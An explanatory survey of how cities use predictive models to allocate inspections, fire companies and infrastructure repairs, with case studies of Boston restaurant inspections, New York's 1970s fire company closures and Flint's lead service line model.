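# Machine Learning in Urban Planning and Public Infrastructure Allocation

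## How cities turn predictions into decisions about places

City governments decide what owners may build on each piece of land, where to spend public money, which buildings to inspect, and how to allocate crews, vehicles and repairs. They rarely have the staff or money to do everything at once, so each decision also determines who has to wait. For about half a century, some cities have used computer models to help make these decisions. Many of the newer models use machine learning, in which a computer learns from past examples how to predict an outcome.

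Four kinds of decision are common: zoning, siting of investment, inspection and allocation of services. Zoning law governs what may be built where, and San Francisco's city economists have used a statistical model to estimate how many homes a proposed rezoning would add. Siting of investment includes deciding where to put parks, pipes and grants. California gives priority for some of its climate spending to the quarter of its census tracts (small statistical areas, usually of a few thousand residents) that score highest on an index of pollution and vulnerability, according to *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024). In a 2016 trial, Boston gave its health inspectors computer-ranked lists of restaurants. After a hurricane, Tampa used damage data and predictive models to place aid stations on the first day instead of several days later, according to *Algorithmic Governance in the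 United States* (2026), which also warns that such a system could favor politically important areas.

### From old records to new ones

A hypothetical city has 1,000 apartment buildings and enough inspectors to visit 100 of them a year. There are serious fire code violations in 150 of the buildings, such as a blocked exit or a broken alarm, but nobody knows which buildings they are.

The city starts with its past records of inspections, building ages, tenant complaints and unpaid taxes. Its analysts pick a *label*, the recorded outcome they will train a model to predict, which here is "serious violation cited". Each past inspection becomes an example that pairs facts about the building with the label. *Artificial Intelligence and Planning Practice*, a memo for American planners by Wasserman and Flaxman, contrasts this with ordinary programming. A programmer writes instructions that turn inputs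 into outputs, whereas machine learning takes inputs and outputs and produces the program. One common method, the random forest, fits many decision trees to different samples of the records and averages their predictions. Each tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the building predates 1960 or whether tenants complained more than three times.

A flexible model can fit the quirks of old records so closely that it fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) describes the usual safeguard, cross-validation. Analysts train each version of the model on part of the records, measure its errors on the rest, repeat this with different parts held back, and keep the version with the smallest average error. This works well as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but with city records they often don't, because inspectors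 did not choose last year's buildings at random.

The trained model gives each of the 1,000 buildings a *score*, the number used to rank it against the others. In this example, the score is an estimated chance of a serious violation, between 0 and 1. The city also needs an *allocation rule*, which turns scores and a fixed budget into decisions about who gets what. The simplest rule is to sort the buildings from highest to lowest score and visit the top 100. The inspectors then file their reports, and the analysts add them to the existing records to train next year's model.

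If the city had picked 100 buildings at random, it would have found about 15 violations, since 15 percent of all buildings have one. Suppose the top 100 buildings on the ranked list contain 45. The *hit rate*, the share of inspections that find a violation, is then 45 percent instead of 15, with the same inspectors and the same budget. But the inspections still miss 105 of the 150 dangerous buildings, and the hit rate does not measure how many are missed.

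### The same sequence in Boston

Boston tested a version of this, and the sophisticated model mattered less than one might expect. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes the test, which ran for eight weeks in early 2016 with the city's inspection department. The outcome was a weighted count of violations, with 1 point for a minor defect such as standing water, 2 for a critical one such as fruit flies, and 5 for a direct risk of food-borne illness such as poor refrigeration. The researchers compared three ways of ranking the restaurants in each ward: the inspectors' own order, the average number of violations at each restaurant's past inspections, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet, and a random forest trained on past violations and data from the review site Yelp. Each inspector received the top fifteen restaurants from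 every ranking, shuffled into one list.

Restaurants that the inspectors ranked highly averaged 8.19 points. Those ranked highly by the simple average scored 4.02 points more, and those ranked highly by the random forest scored 4.51 points more, so both methods beat the inspectors by roughly half. Most of the gain came from using the old records with either method. The difference between the two algorithms could have been due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference.

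The inspectors visited 61 percent of the restaurants from their own rankings but only about 32 percent of those from either algorithm. The estimated gain is therefore based on only the third or so of the algorithms' recommendations that inspectors visited, and if they skipped places they had good reason to think were clean, the true gain is smaller. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether the visited restaurants ranked much higher on the lists than the others and found only small differences. That is somewhat reassuring, but comparing ranks would not detect whether inspectors chose restaurants based on what they remembered about a kitchen that was missing from the database.

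*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same team, concludes that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. Inspectors often overrode the lists, partly to serve other aims of the department, and outcomes did not improve when they did. All 55 inspection departments the team interviewed left inspectors wide discretion. At least in this line of work, a ranked list is only advice, and a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to its practical results.

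### What the score stands for

The invented city wants to prevent fire deaths, but it cannot train a model on them directly because fatal fires are too rare to leave a useful record for most buildings. It uses "serious violation cited" as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the city cares about. The proxy works well when more dangerous buildings are more likely to be cited, and badly if, say, inspectors cite missing paperwork as readily as locked exits.

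The choice of proxy can change how a lot of money is distributed. Le and Espinoza describe how Nevada replaced an income-based formula for extra school funding with a model that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating. The number of students who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000, and districts cut programs. This could have happened even if the model made no mistakes, because the state had changed its proxy for need from low income to predicted failure to graduate.

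The *objective* is the quantity that analysts design a model or plan to raise or lower, including the weights they give its parts. Compare two buildings in the invented city, one with 4 residents and a score of 0.6, the other with 60 residents and a score of 0.3. If the objective is violations found, the small building comes first. If it is the number of residents living with a violation, the same scores give expected figures of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.3 × 60 = 18, and the large building comes first. Boston made a similar choice when it set weights of 1, 2 and 5, which count one failed refrigerator as much as five puddles. Boston's lists also had an effect that was not part of the objective. Both algorithms ranked fewer chain restaurants and more restaurants with ethnic cuisine near the top than the inspectors did. Glaeser and colleagues point out that managers who object to this have to write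 an explicit fairness constraint.

After a year of inspections, the invented city has labels for 100 buildings. It has none for the other 900, which may also have violations. Labels like these, recorded only where the city chose to look or act, are called *selective labels*. Suppose a river divides the city, with half the buildings and half the violations on each side. In the year before the model arrived, inspectors made 80 visits on the east bank, where their office is, and 20 on the west. They would have found about 12 violations in the east and 3 in the west, so anyone who counted the violations on file would think the east was four times as dangerous. Dividing by the number of visits, as Boston's simple ranking did, corrects this, since 12 out of 80 and 3 out of 20 are both 15 percent. But it doesn't help with buildings that no inspector has ever entered, and it helps little where inspectors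 chose their visits on hunches they never wrote down.

If the analysts train on the raw counts anyway, the model will direct more of next year's visits to the east bank, inspectors will record more violations there, and the east will look even worse the following year. This cycle is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's decisions change the data or the places that the city's later decisions are based on. The places can change if, for example, landlords on the west bank notice that nobody comes and stop replacing alarms.

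How much this matters depends on the *horizon*, the length of time over which the city counts a decision's effects. Over one year, 45 hits are simply better than 15. Over ten years, the city also has to account for the western landlords, and it may be worth using some of the 100 visits to inspect randomly chosen buildings and learn about conditions where scores are low. Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that inspections also deter violations, an effect that a count of violations found leaves out. A city can replace a bad inspection list next season, but a rezoning or a trunk sewer commits a district for decades, and the people who chose the objective have usually left office by the time the results are known.

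### Finding a problem and fixing it

A score of 0.6 means that a building probably has a violation, but a visit may not make anyone safer if the owner doesn't repair it. Suppose that 20 visits to the highest-scoring buildings find 12 violations, but the owners are close to bankruptcy and repair only 2. Another 20 visits to lower-scoring buildings find only 6 violations, but the owners repair 5.

Athey distinguishes between units that are at risk and units that an intervention would help most. Identifying the second group is a causal question and requires different data, either from a randomized experiment or from a historical accident that resembles one. In Athey's example, high room prices predict full hotels because hotels raise prices as they fill up, but a chain would not fill its rooms by raising prices. Zoning data can mislead in the same way. If a city tends to loosen its rules where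 developers already want to build, the rezoned blocks will show many new homes, but some of those homes would have been built under the old rules.

Prediction is sometimes enough for a city to decide where to act. In Athey's example, doctors who could tell that a patient would die within the year would not need an experiment to know that a hip replacement was a bad idea. Similarly, a city can rely on prediction when the benefit of acting is well understood and roughly equal from place to place, and only the location of the problem is unknown. Fire inspections nearly meet these conditions if a citation almost always leads to a repair. Decisions about where to put a park or a business grant are much further from meeting them, because the benefit itself is in doubt.

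### Regressions, indices, simulations and optimizers

Many of the models cities use, such as regressions, are not machine learning in the narrow sense. In a regression, an analyst chooses the form of an equation, for example that violations rise in a straight line with a building's age, and estimates the coefficients from data. The boundary with machine learning is blurred, and Athey sees the difference mainly in how the methods are used. Economists have traditionally specified one model and focused on a particular coefficient in it, while machine-learning methods compare many models and keep the one that predicts best on records held back for testing.

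An index needs no label. Officials pick indicators of need, sort places into categories or add up points, and set the threshold above which a place qualifies. The indices that Le and Espinoza reviewed each use fewer than 25 indicators, while several of the predictive systems use more than 100, so an index is easier to trace but cruder. A simulation applies rules about how things behave (a fire engine leaves its station, drives at a certain speed, stays a certain time at the scene) over many simulated days so that planners can compare arrangements. An optimizer searches the possible arrangements for the one that does best on a stated objective within a budget. Planners often combine these methods. For example, an optimizer can use a forecast of demand for electric-car charging to pick sites for the chargers.

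Cities face much the same hard choices with machine learning as with other methods. Someone has to define a good day for a simulation, write the objective for an optimizer, and choose the proxies that make up an index. Gaps in the records also affect every method. Le and Espinoza warn that a city that measures homelessness by shelter use will overlook people who avoid shelters because they feel unsafe there. That omission would distort both an index and a trained model. Machine learning mostly adds scale, opacity, and a heavier dependence on past labels.

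### How common these tools are

Predictive models are still a small part of what local governments do with AI. In the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), a survey that only a third of English councils answered, 83 percent of respondents were using or exploring generative AI, which produces text and images, and 20 percent were using or exploring predictive AI. In *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 published case studies from British councils and found mostly note-taking, transcription and translation, some forecasting of demand for services, and little solid measurement of whether the tools worked.

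Patchy evidence suggests a similar picture in the United States. Jordan's *How NLC’s AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI* (2026), an article for the National League of Cities, reports that 96 percent of mayors are interested in AI, but only 9 percent of local governments have formal policies for its internal use. In Wisconsin, just 2 percent of the local governments that use AI apply it to large and complex problems, according to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026). That figure comes from a survey that sent out 579 questionnaires and received 92 replies, many from villages. Big cities do more with AI. New York, one of the few to publish a list of its tools, reported 86 for 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The American Planning Association's *Making Sense of Emerging Practice* describes a database of more than 70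 examples of AI in planning from the United States and abroad as of September 2026, most of them in permitting and transportation.

Such counts depend heavily on what people call AI. Le and Espinoza include indices with fixed rules. An official answering a questionnaire about AI might well leave out such an index, or a regression that has been in a spreadsheet for ten years, so the surveys probably understate how many decisions about places already start from a score.

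## New York's fire companies in the 1970s: response time as the objective

By the late 1960s, New York's Fire Department often had more alarms than free crews. Alarms rose from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while firefighting resources stayed almost constant (Green and Kolesar, 2004, *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*). Some fire companies, each a crew with its vehicle, went out more than 8,000 times a year, or nearly once an hour.

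In 1968 Mayor John Lindsay's administration and the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had worked mainly for the US military, set up the New York City-Rand Institute to study the city's problems. Its fire project lasted until 1975, and Kolesar was a member, so this retrospective is partly an insider's account. The researchers built simulations and fitted a short formula to measurements; they did not use machine learning. But the city later used a calculated score, each region's expected response time, to decide which neighborhoods would lose fire companies, and people still disagree about how much of the Bronx burned as a result.

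### What the city changed in 1972

The team spent months cleaning five years of punch-card alarm records. It then built a simulation to compare ways of locating and dispatching companies without experimenting on real fires. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) describes the simulation.

The simulation helped explain why adding companies had brought so little relief. In 1967 the department put a new company, Engine 85, in the same firehouse as the overworked Engine 82, expecting to halve its workload. A year later they were the two busiest engine companies in the city. According to the institute's explanation, quoted in Wolfe's *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, dispatchers were supposed to send three engine companies, which pump water, and two ladder companies to every alarm, but often had fewer available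 in busy hours. The new company filled the gaps, mostly as an unneeded second or third engine at trash fires and false alarms. The institute's answer was "adaptive response", sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious.

In November 1972 the city expanded adaptive response in the areas with the most fires, disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), a report by the modelers themselves (Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues), put the savings at more than $5 million a year and described the new distribution of companies as more equitable.

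Residents and two firefighters, one of them the union president, sued to stop the changes. According to the ruling in *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), two of the six closings and five of the seven moves were in what the judge called ghetto areas. The number of engines serving Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant would fall from 72 to 67. The judge let the plan go ahead for lack of evidence about its specific consequences, but found that the plaintiffs had raised a substantial question about unequal protection.

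### The square-root law

Senior officials mostly wanted to know how many companies each part of the city needed. Green and Kolesar recall Kolesar wondering aloud whether some simple law could answer this, and the project's leader, Edward Blum, replying at once that distance is the square root of area. If four times as many companies share a district, each covers a quarter of the land, and the typical trip is half as long. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, confirmed the relation with theoretical models, simulation data and field measurements. It can be written as

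average distance = k × √(area ÷ free companies),

where free companies are those not already out on a call and k is a constant.

Closing fire companies does much more harm when a district already has many fires. For example, a district of 16 square miles might have 20 companies, with 4 busy and 16 free on a quiet afternoon. The constant k cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, so only the square root matters, and √(16/16) is 1. If the city removes 4 companies, 12 are free, √(16/12) is about 1.15, and the average trip is about 15 percent longer. On a bad night, 12 of the original 20 companies are busy and 8 are free, which gives √(16/8), or about 1.41. Removing the same 4 companies leaves only 4 free, √(16/4) is 2, and the average trip is about 41 percent longer.

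The published version, in Kolesar's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* (1975), predicts time instead of distance:

ET = α + β[A/(n − λES)]^γ.

Here ET is the expected travel time, A the area, n the number of engines stationed there, λ the alarm rate, and ES the average service time per alarm, summed over the engines that respond. The product λES is the average number of busy engines. If 12 alarms an hour each occupy two engines for half an hour, an average of 12 engines are busy. The constants α, β and γ come from data. If α is 0 and γ is one half, the formula gives the same percentages as the example above.

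In practice, travel time rises less steeply than distance because a fire engine takes a while to reach full speed. Kolesar, Walker and Hausner found in *Determining Relation Between Fire Engine Travel Times and Travel Distances* (1975) that time grows with the square root of distance on short trips and linearly on longer ones. A short trip that becomes 41 percent longer therefore takes only about 19 percent more time.

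The modelers accounted for busy companies by using an average, which can understate the effect of removing companies. Suppose 4 companies in the example district are busy during the quiet half of the hours and 12 during the bad half. With the average of 8 busy, the formula predicts that removing 4 companies lengthens trips by 22 percent. Calculating the distances for quiet and bad hours separately, then averaging them, gives 31 percent, and the gap is wider if most alarms come in the bad hours. The institute reduced this problem by treating peak and off-peak hours separately. But Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, complain that it assumed an off-peak alarm rate of 40 percent of the peak rate instead of analyzing the records. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, both epidemiologists, have been the project's most persistent critics since the 1970s.

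Traffic played little part in the model because the field experiment found that traffic and the hour of day had only minor effects on average speed. Wolfe quotes the fuller report, which put the drop in speed at about 20 percent in the worst hour of the morning. Wallace and Wallace count 2,000 timed trips in a lopsided sample of 15 units, with 11 in Lower Manhattan, the rest in Brooklyn and Queens, and no engines. Wolfe answers that engines lacked odometers precise enough for the test, that the researchers spared the busiest companies the extra work, and that satellite tracking has since confirmed the results. Green and Kolesar add that other cities have revalidated the travel-time model.

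The institute's model handled physical barriers less well. Wallace and Wallace say that the institute measured the distance between the firehouse and the alarm box in a straight line. A fitted constant can correct for the average detour in a region, but it applies the same correction to a block cut off by an expressway as to one on a through street.

### Equal times for equal hazards

To decide which companies to close, the department needed an allocation rule as well as a formula for travel time. Fire Commissioner John O'Hagan described the rule under oath in *Towns v. Beame* (1974), a lawsuit over a later round of closings. The department divided the city into 21 regions and sorted them into seven types of fire hazard, such as high-rise offices, dense housing and small frame houses. It then looked for regions where the average response time was lower than in other regions of the same type.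 Officials chose companies to close within those regions after calculating the effects on distance, time and workload and checking that neighboring companies could cover the area.

Equalizing response times does not always minimize total delay, though the rule is appealing because people facing similar dangers should wait about equally long for help. For example, two regions of the same hazard type might each cover 16 square miles, one with 16 free companies and the other with 4. Closing one company raises the square-root term from 1 to 1.03 in the well-covered region and from 2 to 2.31 in the thinly covered one, an increase more than nine times as large. If both regions have the same number of fires, closing a company in the well-covered region adds less total delay. But if that region has twelve times as many fires, closing a company there adds more, and the balancing rule would still select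 it.

Differences of that size were plausible. A 1970 White House memo by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, which Wallace and Wallace reprint in part, put the alarm rate per square mile in one poor area at 13 times the city's average. The institute's researchers understood the trade-off. Green and Kolesar describe an allocation model by their colleague Kenneth Rider in which managers had to make a value judgment about where to set a parameter that ranged from the lowest citywide average response time to equal times across regions.

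The rule tended to select districts with many fires, and Thomson (2012) explains why in *Fire Department Performance Management*. In good years the department opened companies where fires were frequent, which shortened response times there. In bad years those short response times made the same districts look overserved. The hazard classes were too broad to offer much protection against this. Wallace and Wallace point out that the institute put East Flatbush, Astoria and Riverdale in one class despite their different housing, and that averages over large regions concealed the worst clusters of fires.

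### Which closures the models supported

The city's finances worsened after 1972, and the mayor's office asked the Fire Department for more closings. In 1974 Mayor Abraham Beame announced twelve, but O'Hagan persuaded him to accept eight and cut fireboats and support units instead, according to Wolfe. The figures below for 1972 and 1974 come from the two lawsuits, and those for 1975 come from Wolfe.

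| When | What the city did | Where | Role of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1972 | Disbanded 6 companies, moved 7 | 7 of the 13 changes in "ghetto areas" | Partial basis for the choice |
| December 1974 | Ordered 8 closings | 5 to 7 of the 8 in minority areas, depending on the count | Officials used the allocation model to find regions |
| July 1975 | Closed 21 companies, reopened all within about 17 days | 1 of the 21 in the Bronx | Uncertain |
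| November 1975 | Closed 7 companies | None in the Bronx | Allocation model and siting model |

RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) describes the 1972 changes as "based partially on this analysis", while Wallace and Wallace call the allocation model their sole basis. The evidence for the model's role in 1974 is O'Hagan's sworn statement. From 1975 the department also had a siting model, which compared the effects of removing particular companies, and both critics and modelers agree that it influenced the closings. Green and Kolesar write that it played a central role in the decisions, alongside other considerations, "some overtly political". Wallace and Wallace attribute the 1975 cuts to both models without separating July from November. The July closings are weak evidence of the models' lasting effects, because they accompanied the layoff of 1,600 firefighters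 in a single day and the city reversed them as soon as money arrived.

The totals vary with what people count. Green and Kolesar report that by 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 companies. Wolfe counts 28 disbandings and 23 openings from 1965 to 1977, with the Bronx gaining 10 companies and losing 5. That period includes the expansion of the late 1960s, so the losses look smaller than they would in a count starting in 1972.

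The models helped the city in court. The judge in *Towns v. Beame* assumed for the sake of argument that seven of the eight closings were in minority areas, but accepted that the city had based its choice on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data" and called the pattern fortuitous. The court heard two days of evidence and ruled the day before the closings took effect. It was deciding whether the city had discriminated by race and did not examine whether response time was a good objective. According to Wolfe, both lawsuits later lapsed without a final judgment.

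### What a minute of response time was worth

The researchers knew that response time was only a proxy. Carter and Ignall discussed using internal measures of the fire service instead of deaths and damage, and the difficulty of handling events as rare as deaths. In 1970, the worst year, fires killed 310 people in New York, by Wolfe's figures. That is fewer than one death per fire company, far too few to show which firehouse was saving the most lives. The researchers had no usable records of actual response times, but they could time a sample of trips, use their model to calculate expected times for the rest of the city, and predict how closing a firehouse would change them. In a 1975 passage that Thomson quotes, the modelers presumed that shorter times would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown."

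In a memo from about 1972 that Wallace and Wallace quote, Edward Ignall asked what a minute of response time was worth and proposed comparing the distance companies traveled with the damage in fire records. Wallace and Wallace treat the memo as proof that the staff knew they were doing bad science. It could equally show that Ignall was trying to fix a known weakness, since he later co-wrote the study it proposed.

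RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) covers 115,000 structural fires in New York from 1968 to 1970. It defines a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15 percent of a building's contents. It estimates that 3 to 7 percent of fires were already serious when the dispatcher sent the first company. The share of fires that were serious when the company arrived rose with distance in nine of the ten cases examined. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings, it typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile.

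The proxy therefore pointed in the right direction, but the size of the effect depends on what "5 percent" means. It probably means 5 percent of the existing share, because RAND also describes the share for telephone alarms as 10 percent smaller, which cannot mean 10 percentage points when the whole share is at most 7 percent. On that reading, if 5 percent of fires are serious, an extra mile raises the share to 5.25 percent. If a closure lengthened a half-mile trip by 41 percent, or about a fifth of a mile, the share would rise from 5 percent to about 5.05 percent. If RAND meant percentage points, it would rise to about 6 percent, a considerable difference in a district with thousands of fires a year.

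The study is a limited defense of the closures. It concerns the first company to arrive, in years before the city cut back, and has little bearing on what happens when the second and third companies are also late or when a fire spreads next door. Wallace and Wallace note that another two to ten minutes can pass between reaching the alarm box and getting water on the fire, with longer delays in crowded tenements, so areas with equal travel times could still be unequally protected. RAND also published its findings after most of the closures.

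### The dispute over the Bronx fires

Wallace and Wallace argue that the cuts did lasting damage to whole neighborhoods. In their account, smaller first responses and fewer companies allowed ordinary fires to destroy buildings. Landlords then abandoned nearby buildings, and both fire and abandonment spread from block to block like a contagious disease. They link the closures to "planned shrinkage", the idea of withdrawing services from declining areas, which the city's housing administrator, Roger Starr, promoted publicly in 1976. They also cite a 1970 report by Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx. Kirby said that recently added companies would help handle the expected increase in fires, and he asked for better housing and sanitation to address its causes.

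Joe Flood's book *The Fires* (2010) also blames the closures, but attributes them mostly to misplaced confidence. According to *The Fires Next Time*, a review in *New Politics*, Flood argues that landlord arson caused only a minority of the fires and that officials let ordinary fires burn out of control because they trusted RAND's models. The reviewer accepts much of this but thinks Flood leaves out racism, and that officials could not have ignored the disaster for so long without it.

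The modelers replied to the Wallaces in the journal *Management Science* in 1980. Wolfe, citing that exchange, reports that the Wallaces had projected 340 civilian fire deaths for 1976 and that there were 289. Wolfe also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths per thousand structural fires in 1972–1978, down from 6.1 in 1958–1971. These figures are evidence against the claim that individual fires became deadlier. They do not settle whether the closures led to more fires, because the death rate per fire does not measure how many fires there were. In their later retrospective, Green and Kolesar judge the fire project's success mainly by savings, prizes and adoption in practice, none of which would reveal damage to neighborhoods.

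Wolfe belongs to O'Hagan's family and has an evident stake in the chief's reputation, but readers can check some of the rebuttal against public data. Flood wrote that one Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and only nine in 1980. Census figures show 836 *housing units* in 1970 and 1,009 in 1980, and the population also grew. New Politics repeats Flood's number as fact. Flood also deplores the closing of twelve busy companies, but Wolfe shows that the city redeployed five of them within the same borough, four within three quarters of a mile.

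The same census tables show that the destruction was real. In a second tract that Flood mentions, total housing units rose, but units in older buildings fell from 1,523 to 811. Across the Bronx, 38 tracts lost at least half their housing units.

### Other causes of the fires

The closures cannot have started the rise in fires, because alarms had nearly doubled by 1968, when the department was still adding companies. In Wolfe's tables, structural fires in the Bronx rose another 26 percent between 1969 and 1975, from 10,937 to 13,738, compared with 16 percent citywide. That fits the Wallaces' argument, but also several others, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came after November 1972. Structural fires in the Bronx then fell to 10,054 in 1978, perhaps partly because fewer buildings remained.

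Insurance gave some owners a reason to neglect or burn their buildings. After the riots of the 1960s, many insurers refused to cover Black neighborhoods. The federal government gave insurers a backstop, and in exchange they had to offer coverage to owners in "riot-prone" areas through FAIR plans, according to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* Payouts could exceed a building's value, and Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* (2025) describes the historian Bench Ansfield's argument that this "insurance gap" made arson profitable. Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns* reports that New York's plan had lost $68.5 million by 1977.

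*The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared neighborhoods before and after these insurance plans began, according to whether they likely had access to the plans and whether their state took part. It found that the plans led to significant disinvestment in housing. This is better causal evidence than either side has produced about the fire companies, but it concerns disinvestment in general and does not estimate what share of the Bronx fires insurance caused. Ansfield's *Born in Flames* also describes landlord arson in cities across the United States during the same years, which makes it less likely that the main cause was peculiar to New York's Fire Department.

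The share of fires that were arson is uncertain because the city recorded arson only where fire marshals investigated, a problem known as selective labels. The marshals confirmed 3,600 to 4,600 cases a year from 1972 to 1977, when a typical year had more than 50,000 structural fires. But according to Wolfe, a senior chief estimated at the time that 25 to 40 percent of structural fires were deliberate. That estimate does not separate fires set by landlords from those set by tenants, vandals and thieves.

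Budget cuts and politics, not just the models, also affected fire protection. The mayor's office decided how much to cut. Thomson notes that in 1975 the city reduced crews from five firefighters to four on engines and from six to five on ladder trucks. The institute had proposed matching the number of companies on duty to the evening peak in fires, but the firefighters' union defeated every version, so the department kept the same number on duty around the clock.

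The models' influence is clearest in the choice of which companies to close and in the city's ability to defend that choice in court. No one knows how many homes burned because of it. Estimating the number would require comparing similar districts that did and did not lose a company, and judging what the city would have closed without the models. Closing the least busy companies would have spared the South Bronx but lengthened trips in places like Staten Island, where firehouses were already far apart. In an academic article that Thomson quotes, the Wallaces themselves wrote only that the decline in fire service "appear[s] to have triggered" the epidemic of fires.

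Later Fire Department decisions are better evidence that the objective could produce this pattern without any plan to empty the Bronx. In 2003 and 2011, under a different mayor and long after the institute had closed, the department closed or proposed to close 26 companies. It chose the companies on the 2011 list based on response times and workload. Thomson mapped all 26 and found that 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls, which were also among the poorest in the city.

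## Flint's lead pipes: an accurate model that the city stopped using

In Flint, Michigan, crews could test a model's predictions by digging a hole and looking at the pipe, whereas New York's modelers never established how many lives a minute of response time would save. The result also depended little on who dug, while restaurant inspectors differ in what they cite. The city still stopped using the model after about a year and a half, for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy.

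In April 2014 an emergency manager appointed by the state to run Flint's finances switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. The city did not treat the river water properly, and for 18 months the water corroded the pipes and carried lead into homes. Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the water main. In 2016 the city set up a program called FAST Start to replace the lead lines and the galvanized steel ones, which it also considered hazardous.

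### Unreliable records and expensive holes

Nobody knew where the hazardous lines were. According to *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018), the modelers' own account, officials found a set of hand-marked maps and more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement. Outside helpers digitized both for the city. Many entries were blank, and others read "Copper/Lead" with no indication of which part of the line was copper and which was lead.

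Each service line has a public part under the street and a private part that runs into the basement. A home needs a new line if either part is hazardous. Abernethy and colleagues compared the records with what crews found at several thousand homes. Of the 1,489 lines recorded as copper, about a quarter had lead or galvanized steel in at least one part. Of the 84 recorded as lead, 24 were copper throughout. Of the 2,034 with no known material, only 152 were copper throughout. Crews had often dug where they expected lead, so the copper records were probably more reliable across the whole city than these figures suggest, but they were still too inaccurate to plan from.

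Unnecessary digs were expensive. Contractors received about $5,000 to dig up and replace a line, and about $2,500 if they dug and found only copper, because they still had to break and relay the concrete. A hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up through a hose, was a cheaper way to check a line. It cost as little as $250 per home, but it could not get through pavement, and 20 to 25 percent of attempts failed.

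### How the model chose where to dig

Jacob Abernethy, Eric Schwartz and their colleagues, most of them then at the University of Michigan, began volunteering with the program in the summer of 2016. They had data on all 55,893 parcels in the city, including age, value and location, along with the old records and water tests. They also had the results of more than 3,000 state inspections of the private part of the line, which inspectors could check without digging because the pipe was visible in the basement.

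Few homes had verified pipe materials that could serve as training labels. Crews had checked both the public and private parts of the service line at only 36 homes, and 33 of those had hazardous lines. For the next phase, program staff picked 200 homes with high lead readings or vulnerable residents, such as young children and the elderly. The first results showed lead in the public part of 165 of 171 lines.

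These labels were selective because staff had chosen homes where they expected to find lead. Most of the homes were also in three neighborhoods, so a model trained on them would probably predict too much lead elsewhere. In late 2016 the researchers estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing, but the program eventually found no more than about 13,000. Vacant homes may explain part of the gap, since about a third of Flint's houses were empty and the program later left many of them out.

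To get a more representative sample, the researchers persuaded the program to send hydrovacs around the city, and at first they chose most of the homes themselves. Their paper describes a series of steps that the city would repeat until the money ran out.

The first step is to estimate the probability that each part of a home's line is hazardous. A method called XGBoost does this by building decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A second model then adjusts these estimates by location, because nearby homes may share something missing from the data, such as a builder who preferred lead. The adjustment mostly follows local results in a precinct with hundreds of checked homes, but stays close to the citywide pattern in a precinct with only two or three.

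The next step is to decide which homes to inspect by hydrovac. The researchers' rule picks homes partly at random, with more weight on uncertain cases, and in practice it favored homes with scores near 70 percent. Inspecting the homes with the highest scores would teach the researchers little, since crews would dig those yards anyway. In the researchers' simulations, hydrovacs found hazardous lines 91 percent of the time when sent to the highest-scoring homes and 63 percent of the time when sent to random homes. Their rule saved more money than either approach, so the higher hit rate at this stage did not lead to greater savings.

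A $250 inspection saves a $2,500 dig if the line is copper, so it is worth doing when the chance of copper is above 10 percent. If a quarter of inspections fail, the threshold rises to about 13 percent.

After the hydrovac results come in, the analysts retrain the model, and replacement crews go to the homes with the highest scores. The crews' findings become new labels for the next round.

Abernethy and colleagues tested the model on 1,606 homes held out of training. It classified 91.6 percent correctly, catching 97 percent of the hazardous lines but also flagging 27 percent of the safe ones. (One passage of the paper swaps the two error rates, but the other figures fit only this reading.) When given a random hazardous home and a random safe one, the model scored the hazardous one higher about 94 percent of the time. A random forest did almost as well. The test included only homes that crews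 had already chosen to check, so the result is weaker evidence about the rest of the city.

### Hit rates with and without the model

By the end of September 2017, crews had found lines that needed replacing in 81.2 percent of the program's replacement visits. The paper also reports a 98 percent hit rate, from a simulation of the full procedure on the roughly 6,500 homes already checked. In the simulation, the average cost per replaced line fell from $5,818 to $5,196, which would save about $11 million over 18,000 replacements. The simulation did not include crews' travel time between scattered homes.

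The best independent account is Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of Alexis Madrigal's report for The Atlantic. It reports that through 2017, crews replaced pipes at 6,228 of 8,833 inspected homes, a hit rate of 70 percent. This rate is lower than 81 percent, probably because it includes hydrovac inspections. Michael McDaniel, the retired general who ran the program, put the rate for the last months of 2017 at well over 80 percent. In 2018 the city handed the work to AECOM, a national engineering firm, which did not use the model. By mid-December its contractors had explored 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15 percent.

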